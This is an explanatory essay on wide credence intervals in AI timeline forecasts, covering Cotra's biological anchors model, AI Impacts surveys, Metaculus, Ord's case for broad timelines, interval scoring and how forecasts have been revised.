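# Wide credence intervals in AI timeline forecasts

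## What does a wide AI timeline forecast say, and how is one made?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or impact. Some forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks. Others concern transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasters publish probabilities spread over several decades and regard naming a single date as a mistake. Three forecasts of this kind come up often: Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors; the surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts; and the continuously updated community forecast on the website Metaculus.

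Bio Anchors is the easiest forecast to learn from because Cotra published her working. She wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and released it as a draft. Her release note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". According to a 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, her model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and is still below 90% when the model ends in 2100.

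### Reading the curve

These are cumulative probabilities, so the 47% for 2050 includes the probability for every earlier year. Subtracting the figure for one date from the figure for a later date gives the probability between them. Cotra's model puts 39 percentage points between 2030 and 2050, or about two points a year, and 31 points between 2050 and 2100, or about 0.6 points a year. The distribution is the full assignment of probability to dates.

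The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, here 2052. The model gives less than a 2% chance of arrival in 2052 itself, so the median is not a prediction for that year. The mode, the single most likely year, probably falls in the 2030s or 2040s, where the curve climbs fastest, and even that year has only a few per cent of the probability. After the median, the curve flattens into a right tail, where probability is spread thinly over late dates. About 22% of the probability lies beyond 2100, including the chance that arrival never happens.

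An 80% interval runs from the date when cumulative probability reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%. The Bio Anchors interval starts in 2031 and does not end this century.

Such a range is a credence interval. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so the 80% is the probability the forecaster gives to transformative AI arriving within the range. A 95% confidence interval in statistics is different, because its percentage describes the procedure that produced it. Over many repeated samples, intervals built that way would contain the true value about 95% of the time. The 80% can't be read this way because nobody can draw repeated samples of the arrival of transformative AI.

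The two kinds of interval sometimes appear in the same document. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran Cotra's model on numbers from a 2022 forecasting tournament and got medians from about 2065 to beyond 2100. They treat that range as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate of the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of forecasting political questions. The range describes uncertainty about the group's median estimate, so it doesn't mean there is a 90% chance of arrival between those dates.

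Quoted figures for Bio Anchors also differ a little. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Epoch AI explains that 2050 is a round number, chosen to avoid seeming too precise. The five-year gap between the two medians matters little on a curve this wide.

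### From brains to dates

Cotra replaced the question of when transformative AI will arrive with the narrower question of what year a developer could afford the computation to train it. She meant a single model that, run in many copies, would have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. The answer depends on a requirement (how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020) and a budget (how much computation a developer could buy in each later year).

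To estimate the requirement, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and asked how much it took to "train" the brain. That question has no single answer, so she used several anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation one brain does between birth and the age of 32. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. She adjusted this upwards by several powers of ten, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. At some 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second for roughly a billion years, the total is about 10⁴¹.

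The other anchors start from the brain's running speed and ask how much training a model of that speed would need. Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. Her central value was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The term in brackets is the number of training examples, and K is a constant. α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

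H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A second may be enough when the task is to guess the next word, but if the task is to learn a new skill over months, each example may last months. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several years plausible. Because H multiplies everything else, the total is uncertain too, so she split the neural-network anchor into short-, medium- and long-horizon versions. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but sets P to the number of bytes in the human genome, a far smaller number.

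| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ to 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ to 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

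The weights are Cotra's own; Epoch AI's summary swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon figures. The medians are approximate, and are given as a range where Cotra and Epoch AI round differently. Each anchor is a distribution spanning several powers of ten.

Before weighting the anchors, Cotra lowered the probability of small compute requirements, because if a cheap training run were enough, some company would probably have done it already. She reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP and ruled out anything below 10²³, the amount used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon network's.

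Cotra chose the weights by judgement, starting with the chance that every anchor is too low. She put this at 10%, and could see a case for 25% but not for 50%. One of her reasons was that machine learning had already matched some animal abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used. By her figures, the whole AlphaStar run used less computation than one second of evolutionary history. Next she gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon network, or something requiring less computation, would be enough, though she allowed that another person might put the figure near a third. She then divided the 80% among the five anchors that require the least computation. Cotra acknowledged that two careful people could choose quite different weights.

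The budget side extrapolates trends. According to Epoch AI and Hadshar, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that spending then doubles about every two years until it nears a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. In her forecast, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three and a half years. At those rates, a tenfold larger requirement comes within reach about every two and a half years while spending climbs, and about every four years once spending hits its ceiling. The lifetime and evolution anchors lie thirteen factors of ten apart, so they alone could spread the arrival date over some forty or fifty years. Cotra also assumed that prices level off after a millionfold improvement and that gains from algorithms have limits, which is why the curve goes nearly flat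 late in the century.

For each year the model then works out a weighted sum, known as a mixture:

P(affordable by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(requirement under anchor i ≤ budget in year t)

The 10% held back adds nothing to this sum, because Cotra assumed that if all the anchors are too low, transformative AI does not arrive this century. The curve therefore cannot pass 90% by 2100, and would reach 90% only if every anchor were certain to be affordable by then. It reaches 78%. Of the remaining 22 points, ten are the 10% held back and about twelve come from anchors that remain unaffordable. The 80% interval has no upper end because of this one deliberately cautious assumption, not because of a finding about the next century.

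The headline curve also understates Cotra's uncertainty. It uses her best-guess trends for the budget, and she put her conservative and aggressive versions in separate spreadsheets. When Hadshar substituted the superforecasters' median inputs, with computation prices halving every 4.1 years and spending doubling every 8.4, the model's median moved to about 2090. The curve also treats affordable computation as a stand-in for AI's arrival. Karnofsky notes the report's own caveat that it is probably too aggressive for the next few years and too conservative beyond fifty years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, praises much of the framework but calls the headline timeline, centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible.

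### Pooling many people's curves

Researchers can also make a forecast by surveying experts, which requires no theory of the brain. In the 2023 wave of the AI Impacts survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked published AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They defined it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, and to ignore advantages that come merely from being human, such as being accepted on a jury. This definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and it concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. The team combined 1,714 sets of answers.

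Each respondent supplied three points on a curve. Some were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years, while others were given the years and filled in the probabilities. The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers by adjusting two numbers, its shape and its scale. A gamma curve starts at the present and can rise to a peak before trailing off in a long right tail. Because two numbers have to match three points, the fitted curve usually passes near the answers rather than exactly through them. The fit also gives probabilities for years the respondent was never asked about, including those far out in the tail. Since the cumulative probability always approaches 100% eventually, the fit can only represent a person who thinks such machines may never come as someone who expects them very late.

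To make one pooled forecast, Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' cumulative curves year by year. If one respondent gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, the pooled curve stands at 50% in 2040, though neither of them holds that view. The width of the pooled forecast therefore reflects both each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. The pooled curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so 2047 is not strictly the median researcher's estimate, though writers often call it that. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, still relied on the 2023 wave as its survey of researchers in early 2026.

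Metaculus also pools individual curves, but anyone can take part, and participants can revise their entries at any time. The question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), resolves when a single unified software system meets four conditions. It must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a human. The test includes images and audio as well as text, according to the copy of the rules on the prediction market Manifold. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from human-readable instructions when given suitable robotic hardware, score highly on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The robotics condition makes this event different from the one in the AI Impacts survey and from Cotra's.

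On Metaculus, each participant draws a probability curve over dates. The site combines each person's latest curve into a community distribution, giving more weight to recent ones. In mid-2026, with about 1,900 forecasters, that distribution showed a 25% chance by 26 March 2028, 50% by 8 November 2030 and 75% by October 2036. In February, according to 80,000 Hours, the 25% and 50% dates had been 2029 and 2033.

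The range that Metaculus displays is not directly comparable to the Bio Anchors interval. It runs from the 25% date to the 75% date, so it is a 50% interval, and an 80% interval from the same curve would be wider. The Metaculus forecast is still much narrower than Cotra's, whose curve does not reach 75% until some time between 2052 and 2100. Like hers, the Metaculus curve is skewed toward later dates, with less than three years between the lower quartile and the median and almost six between the median and the upper quartile. It also has a long right tail. In a February 2025 copy of the question page, 1.7% of the probability lay after 2199, the last date the question allows.

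### From dates to distributions

Earlier forecasters often named a single year. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec put the processing power of the brain at about 10¹³ operations a second, extended the trend in computer prices, and concluded that supercomputers would match the brain by 2010 and personal computers by about 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil settled on 2029 for a machine that could pass as human in conversation. Moravec's method was similar to Cotra's, but he used one figure for the brain and one trend line, which gave a single date for each type of computer. Cotra spread the figure for the brain over many powers of ten, so the forecast covered a wide range of dates.

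Surveys began asking for probabilities in stages. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) traces these surveys back to one that the computer scientist Donald Michie published in 1973, in which most respondents expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take fifty years or more. Those answers gave a waiting time but no probability. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked highly cited AI authors, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and people at several conferences for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of such intelligence. The median answer for 50% was 2040. The first AI Impacts survey, with 352 responses in 2016, also fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Metaculus opened its AGI question in August 2020, and Cotra posted her draft the following month.

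## Why give a range of decades instead of a date?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the evidence can't pin down when transformative AI will arrive. The essay was written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ord thinks most people who debate whether timelines are short or long should instead hold "broad timelines", which spread over a wide range of dates, and plan accordingly. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

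### Disagreement among informed people

Ord starts from the disagreement among experts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that the people outside that range see things more clearly. Ord thinks nobody can justify believing that about their epistemic peers, people as well informed and as good at weighing evidence as they are, because each of two peers has the clearer view about half the time.

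The argument holds even if the forecasters are not equally reliable. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to automate remote work by the early 2030s and gives Erdil only a 20% chance of being the better guide. Erdil put half his probability after 2045, and 20% of that half is 10%. The forecaster therefore has to leave at least 10% for dates after 2045, so the 80% interval extends at least that far. The forecaster could keep the right tail short only by dismissing Erdil almost completely.

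Deciding how much weight to give each expert is harder. Ord thinks the experts come from different fields and have insights that no single person is well placed to judge. Track records don't yet show which of them forecast better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey on a year of AI progress, in which respondents with timelines of 2030 or earlier did about as well as the others. Skill at forecasting one year may also not carry over to forecasting decades.

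Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. She does so because, in her view, they understand the arguments about as deeply as she does and have much more hands-on experience with the most capable systems. If she is right, disagreement among those engineers should widen a person's range much more than disagreement among everyone who has published a date. Deference also reduces the number of independent opinions, so ten forecasters who all defer to the same engineer provide little more evidence than the engineer alone.

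Another reason to give a wide range is that people who forecast AI tend to make their ranges too narrow. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) describes asking readers of his website about thirty questions. For half of them, readers gave a range that they were meant to be 90% sure would contain the answer. He found ranges so incompatible that at most half could be right, while calibrated readers would have been right about 90% of the time. Carlini could therefore tell that his readers as a group were overconfident before any of the answers were known. His readers were volunteers, and his questions looked only a few years ahead.

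Forecasts that have already resolved show the same fault. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 16 AI questions for which the community had given a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. If those ranges had been well calibrated, about eight answers would have fallen inside them, but only two did. Both of those questions asked how many papers would appear on some topic in a given year, which is about the easiest kind of AI question to forecast. The sample is small, and forecasts of related trends tend to be wrong together.

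### The experts' own ranges

Ord also argues that the experts already hold wide distributions, including those whose names are attached to a single year. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading voice for short timelines. Kokotajlo's forecast concerns AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord reports it, the mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. (He has since moved his forecast earlier, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.)

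A single number can't sum up a wide probability distribution, because almost anyone told "four years" would understand something like three to five. Ord imagines a policy maker who, after seeing the whole distribution, concludes that AI of this kind could come anytime between next year and six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range. He thinks this is a pretty good summary, and that it would work for his own forecast too.

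In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each gave a wide distribution for the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord points out that the distributions overlapped a lot. He suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that ten or twenty years is more likely, and both are right on Ord's own distribution.

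Wide curves aren't necessarily correct just because experts publish them. Forecasters read one another's work, and a wide range is comfortable to publish. But someone defending a narrow range can't cite Kokotajlo as an authority for it.

Carlini's reason for a wide range doesn't depend on anyone else's forecast. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, published in March 2025, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they merely got cheaper and somewhat better. He expected something in between. He knew of no law that limits language models the way physics keeps a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon, and models had repeatedly passed limits that researchers had named. He also knew of nothing that guaranteed further progress. NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold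 in the agency's first seven years, then fell by half within the next five, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. Carlini also had his own record in mind, because he had thought of language models as toys until about 2021.

### Bounding the date

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky defends Bio Anchors on different grounds while accepting most of the criticisms he has heard of it. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra modeled, and he agrees that her model leaves out things almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of assembling the right training data. He therefore uses the model to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could defend, rather than to find the most likely year.

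| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

Suppose that brute-force training would work, and that developers can first afford it in year B. They might find a cheaper method before then, but they wouldn't need to wait any longer. In symbols:

P(arrival by year t) ≥ P(B ≤ t)

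Cotra projects that developers in 2060 could afford some of the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing. They would also have had forty years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would therefore be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics he translates mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

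The bound fails if brute-force training doesn't work, or if affordable computation alone isn't enough. Karnofsky therefore calls it "soft" in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a response to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects such training to stall. Cotra was more cautious about treating the output as a bound. In passages Karnofsky quotes, she agreed that cheaper routes would make her probabilities too low, but thought other distortions pushed them too high, and settled on treating the output as a rough central estimate.

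Karnofsky's limits for 2036 were also narrow. In the *Reply* he mentions several people whose medians, based on the same report, were 15 years or less, which already put them at or above his 50% ceiling. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reports it, has 63% before January 2033. Kokotajlo had several more years of evidence and was forecasting a somewhat different event. Even so, a forecaster can give a wide range of dates and still allow too narrow a range of reasonable opinion.

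### Planning with a wide range

Ord shows what width does to a decision with the example of writing a book. He reckons that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, publish it and let it find readers. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in that time. If the book is worthless once that has happened, its expected value is

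V × (1 − p)

where V is its value if it comes in time and p is the probability that AI comes first. At 20% the book keeps 80% of its value. Someone who puts the probability at 60% should count on 40%.

Whether 40% is enough depends on what else the writer could do. Suppose the book, if it came in time, would do twice as much good as the best project with immediate benefits. If the chance of the book coming too late is 20%, it is still the better choice, by 1.6 to 1. The two are equal at 50%, and at 60% the book is worse, by 0.8 to 1. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for timelines.

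A single date gives a much cruder answer. A planner in 2026 would count the book at full value if the date were 2038 and at nothing if it were 2030. The calculation for the book does use only the probability by year five, so two forecasts with the same probability for that year lead to the same decision, however wide they are. The rest of the curve matters when someone is choosing between projects with different lead times. On Ord's median, a project that needs twelve years keeps half its value.

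Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's distribution puts the chance of arrival at 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared for it alone would have a 65% chance of being wrong. The world will also have changed more if arrival comes later. By 2035 other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may want very different rules. Ord wants governments to hedge more against early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival instead of just hedging against it, and neglecting slow work such as founding a research field or training students.

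Ord also warns against treating uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date one likes. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk because experts also find a quiet year credible. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until events are under way and only the crudest responses are left.

### Which part of the range deserves the most attention?

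Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accepted in a comment under Ord's essay that distributions should be wide, but he still thinks most people should work on short timelines. He argues that few people are preparing for early arrival and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, so effort spent on it does more good. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, more so than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI arrived early. He gives the full automation of AI research and development a probability of about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

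This objection doesn't affect how wide the distribution should be. The value of preparing for a scenario is its probability multiplied by the good that preparation would do if the scenario happened. People in this debate call the second factor leverage. Greenblatt claims that leverage is highest at the early end of the distribution. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note presented as rough, compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away, and that work to improve the world that follows has the most if automation is more than ten years away.

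The note also roughly estimates that, if humanity avoids a takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, partly because a fast transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start now could cut the risk by that much more in the 2027 case. Funders probably can't, because it takes years to build organisations that can spend large sums well. Forethought therefore concedes Greenblatt's point for people much like him, but not for many others.

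Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that forecasters should change their headline to the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, because that is the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. Adapting an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the writer says that if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, humanity would be doing far more than it is doing about AI.

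The stakes justify attention to the early tail, but not a specific threshold of 10%. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, exceeds its cost. If the loss is ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%, and if it is a hundred times the cost, the threshold is 1%. One commenter also objected that a system could pass the tests in Metaculus's AGI questions without being dangerous, in which case the 10% year for those questions would not be a deadline for catastrophe.

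A 10% headline also has a cost in credibility. If the forecasts are calibrated, the named year will pass without the event nine times in ten, and Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the moment they may start complaining. It would also make forecasters look more alike than they are:

| Forecast | 10% year | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | 2027 | 2030 |
| Ord | about 2029 | 2038 |
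| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Bio Anchors | 2031 | 2052 |

These forecasts concern different events and date from different years, so the comparison is loose. But the years by which they give a 10% chance fall within four years of one another, while the medians are spread over 22. The agreement on the 10% years is useful to a ministry deciding whether to prepare at all, but a student deciding whether to start a doctorate also needs the later dates. In the discussion under his essay, Ord suggested covering both by saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

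## Can a wide forecast be shown wrong?

Some critics suspect that wide forecasts appeal to forecasters because someone who allows for both AI next year and AI in thirty years will seldom look foolish. Yudkowsky (2021) made this charge in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, through an imagined conversation with several generations of forecasters. As a teenager in 1999, he had written that 2020 was the most realistic date for AI to improve itself far beyond human ability. He thinks being so plainly wrong did him good because it made him notice his mistake, which a wide, respectable-looking distribution around the same badly derived median would have let him avoid noticing.

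Yudkowsky also argues that a wide interval doesn't fix a bad median. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI in the year when computers could draw 20 watts, and a wide interval around that year would be no more informative. He thinks Bio Anchors has the same fault, because the first AGI will use computation quite differently from a brain or from evolution. In his view, combining several such estimates doesn't help either, though a wide enough spread may include the right answer by coincidence. He was also suspicious that the median in Cotra's 2020 report, about 2050, fit Platt's law, an old joke that AI forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away.

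Another of his arguments in the dialogue weakens the charge of evasion. Someone whose median for AGI is 50,000 years away has an extremely wide distribution, but is making a bold claim by being about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Any distribution that reaches far into the future leaves less probability for the near future, so the forecaster can lose credit if AI arrives soon.

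In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that anyone could measure a forecaster's skill at predicting human extinction caused by AI, because nothing similar has happened before, the event may be very rare, and the wait for an outcome is long. To illustrate the problem of rarity, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell with 95% confidence which forecaster is better.

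Rare events make forecasts hard to test, but this matters much less for AI timelines, where the probabilities in dispute are more like 10% and 50% than one in a million. Timeline forecasts are still hard to test because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AGI, and nobody can score a probability of AGI by 2050 until 2050 unless AGI arrives first.

### Scoring a range

A scoring rule can charge forecasters for width. For an 80% interval, the interval score is

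score = width in years + 10 × years by which arrival falls outside the interval

Lower is better. The 10 comes from dividing 2 by the 20% of probability left outside. Here is how two intervals would do:

| Arrival | 2027–2052 | 2028–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 25 | 4 |
| 2036 | 25 | 44 |

The wide interval contains both dates, but in the first case it still scores much worse than the narrow one. If arrival dates are counted in whole years, the narrow interval scores better for any arrival up to 2034 and worse from 2035 on.

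Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by making an interval wider than their beliefs justify. Moving the late end a year later adds one penalty point, but saves ten if arrival comes after the new end. The move is worthwhile only while they think the chance of a later arrival is above 10%, so they expect their best score when the interval ends at the date by which they think arrival is 90% likely. The same reasoning applies to the early end. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe.

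The interval score doesn't work for Bio Anchors, because its 80% interval has no end date and is therefore infinitely wide. A grader can instead score the probability of arrival by a particular date. Suppose one forecaster gives 27% by the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo did in the forecast Ord described, and another gives 10%. If AI arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 27 to 10, or 2.7 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 90 to 73, or only 1.23 to 1. An observer who initially trusted them equally would then give the second a 55% chance of being the better guide.

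A wide forecast can be shown wrong, but a year without AI's arrival is weak evidence about which of two forecasters to believe. It would take five independent results of that kind to outweigh one arrival. The forecast Yudkowsky made as a teenager failed on a known date, but someone with a broad distribution may have to wait decades for a result as clear.

### The record of Bio Anchors

Cotra's report has now had six years to go wrong. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander concludes that its main mistake was in the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He writes that Cotra, and a 2023 update of her model by Tom Davidson, expected it to grow 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI's data show 10.7 times. On those figures, five years of real growth covered as much ground as about nine years of forecast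 growth. (Alexander gives the same 3.6 for measured growth before algorithmic gains, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no system yet performs. Alexander puts her assumption at about 30% improvement a year and the real figure at 200%, a rate that would halve the computation needed in under eight months. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

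The wide range in Bio Anchors didn't cover its mistake very well. Alexander notes that Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date that is now the typical median forecast. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so this compares Bio Anchors with other forecasts rather than with the outcome. If it does arrive by 2030, a forecaster who gave that a 50% chance will have done better than Cotra, who gave it 8%, by a factor of about six.

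Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned about this years earlier. Alexander quotes him as calling the model "overconfident" because it treated the price of computation and the progress of algorithms as single values. Nearly all the width of its forecast came from the anchors, so a forecast can span a century and still be too narrow.

Alexander thinks the method did well overall. When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030. The extreme anchors also roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

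A 2026 reply to Alexander rejects this defence. Its writer imagines an economist whose growth forecast allows for the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens at the other. Even if the two extremes cancelled out, a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the middle of the forecast too. The writer also thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect a change of method, because much recent progress has come from models that use more computation while answering. Alexander accepts that this change happened but thinks it is too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

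The reply is right that the spread of anchors gave little protection, since the serious error was elsewhere in the model. But Crox could find the faulty input and replace it, which nobody could do for a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts. That makes the model more useful than Yudkowsky allowed, although the corrected median of 2030 has so far matched only other people's forecasts.

Whether Yudkowsky did better is harder to settle. In an online argument in 2025, one participant pointed out that Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022, Yudkowsky had also written that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which the participant read as a median of about 2028. If people are still alive in 2030, those statements may look worse than Cotra's 2050. Yudkowsky answered that his real reply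 to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, and that he had called her timelines too long only because people pressed him for a direction.

The accountability criticism applies to Yudkowsky too. In a 2021 dialogue he declined to give a median, and conceded only that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Cotra published her inputs, so her critics could identify which were wrong and by how much.

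### Did later medians stay inside earlier ranges?

Readers can test a forecaster's range before AGI arrives by comparing it with the forecaster's later medians. These medians should vary less than the possible arrival dates, because new evidence usually removes only part of the uncertainty. If the range is well calibrated, they should nearly always fall inside it. The test is therefore easy to pass, and a median outside the range suggests the range was poorly calibrated.

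| Forecast | Earlier range | Later median | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2026 to April 2038 (50% interval, early 2025) | April 2030 (November 2026) | Yes |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | September 2025 to October 2029 (50% interval, late 2024) | September 2027 (mid-2026) | Yes |
| AI Impacts surveys | 2025 to after 2061 (80% interval, 2016) | 2047 (2023) | Yes |
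| Cotra | 2031 to after 2100 (80% interval, 2020) | 2040 (2022) | Yes |
| Lifland | shortly before 2036 to after 2100 (80% interval, 2021) | 2031 (April 2025) | Probably not |

The Metaculus median for general AI was 4 April 2030 in early 2025, had moved to 2033 by February 2026, and was back at 15 April 2030 after the AI Futures Project published its November update. Anyone who had taken the 2025 range seriously as a statement of uncertainty would have had no reason to be surprised by these shifts.

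Forecasts on the site's other AGI question have held up less well. That question asks about a weaker system, which must be able to do the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and explore a complicated video game, among other things. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median had fallen from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 and then, about a year later, to January 2026. The 2050 median was much too late by the standard of the later forecasts, and the January 2026 median was somewhat too early, since that date passed with the question still open. By then the median had already moved to December 2026, and it later moved to September 2027.

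In the AI Impacts surveys, the pooled median was 2061 in 2016, about 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023. Thirteen years is a large revision to make in one year, but it is small compared with a range that ran from 2025 to beyond 2061. Almost any plausible revision would have stayed within that range, so passing the test is only weak evidence that the forecasts were sound.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the most detailed history of forecast revisions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved later, reaching December 2030 in January 2026. The median of Eli Lifland, his co-author on *AI 2027*, fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 through five successive reductions, then moved later to 2035.

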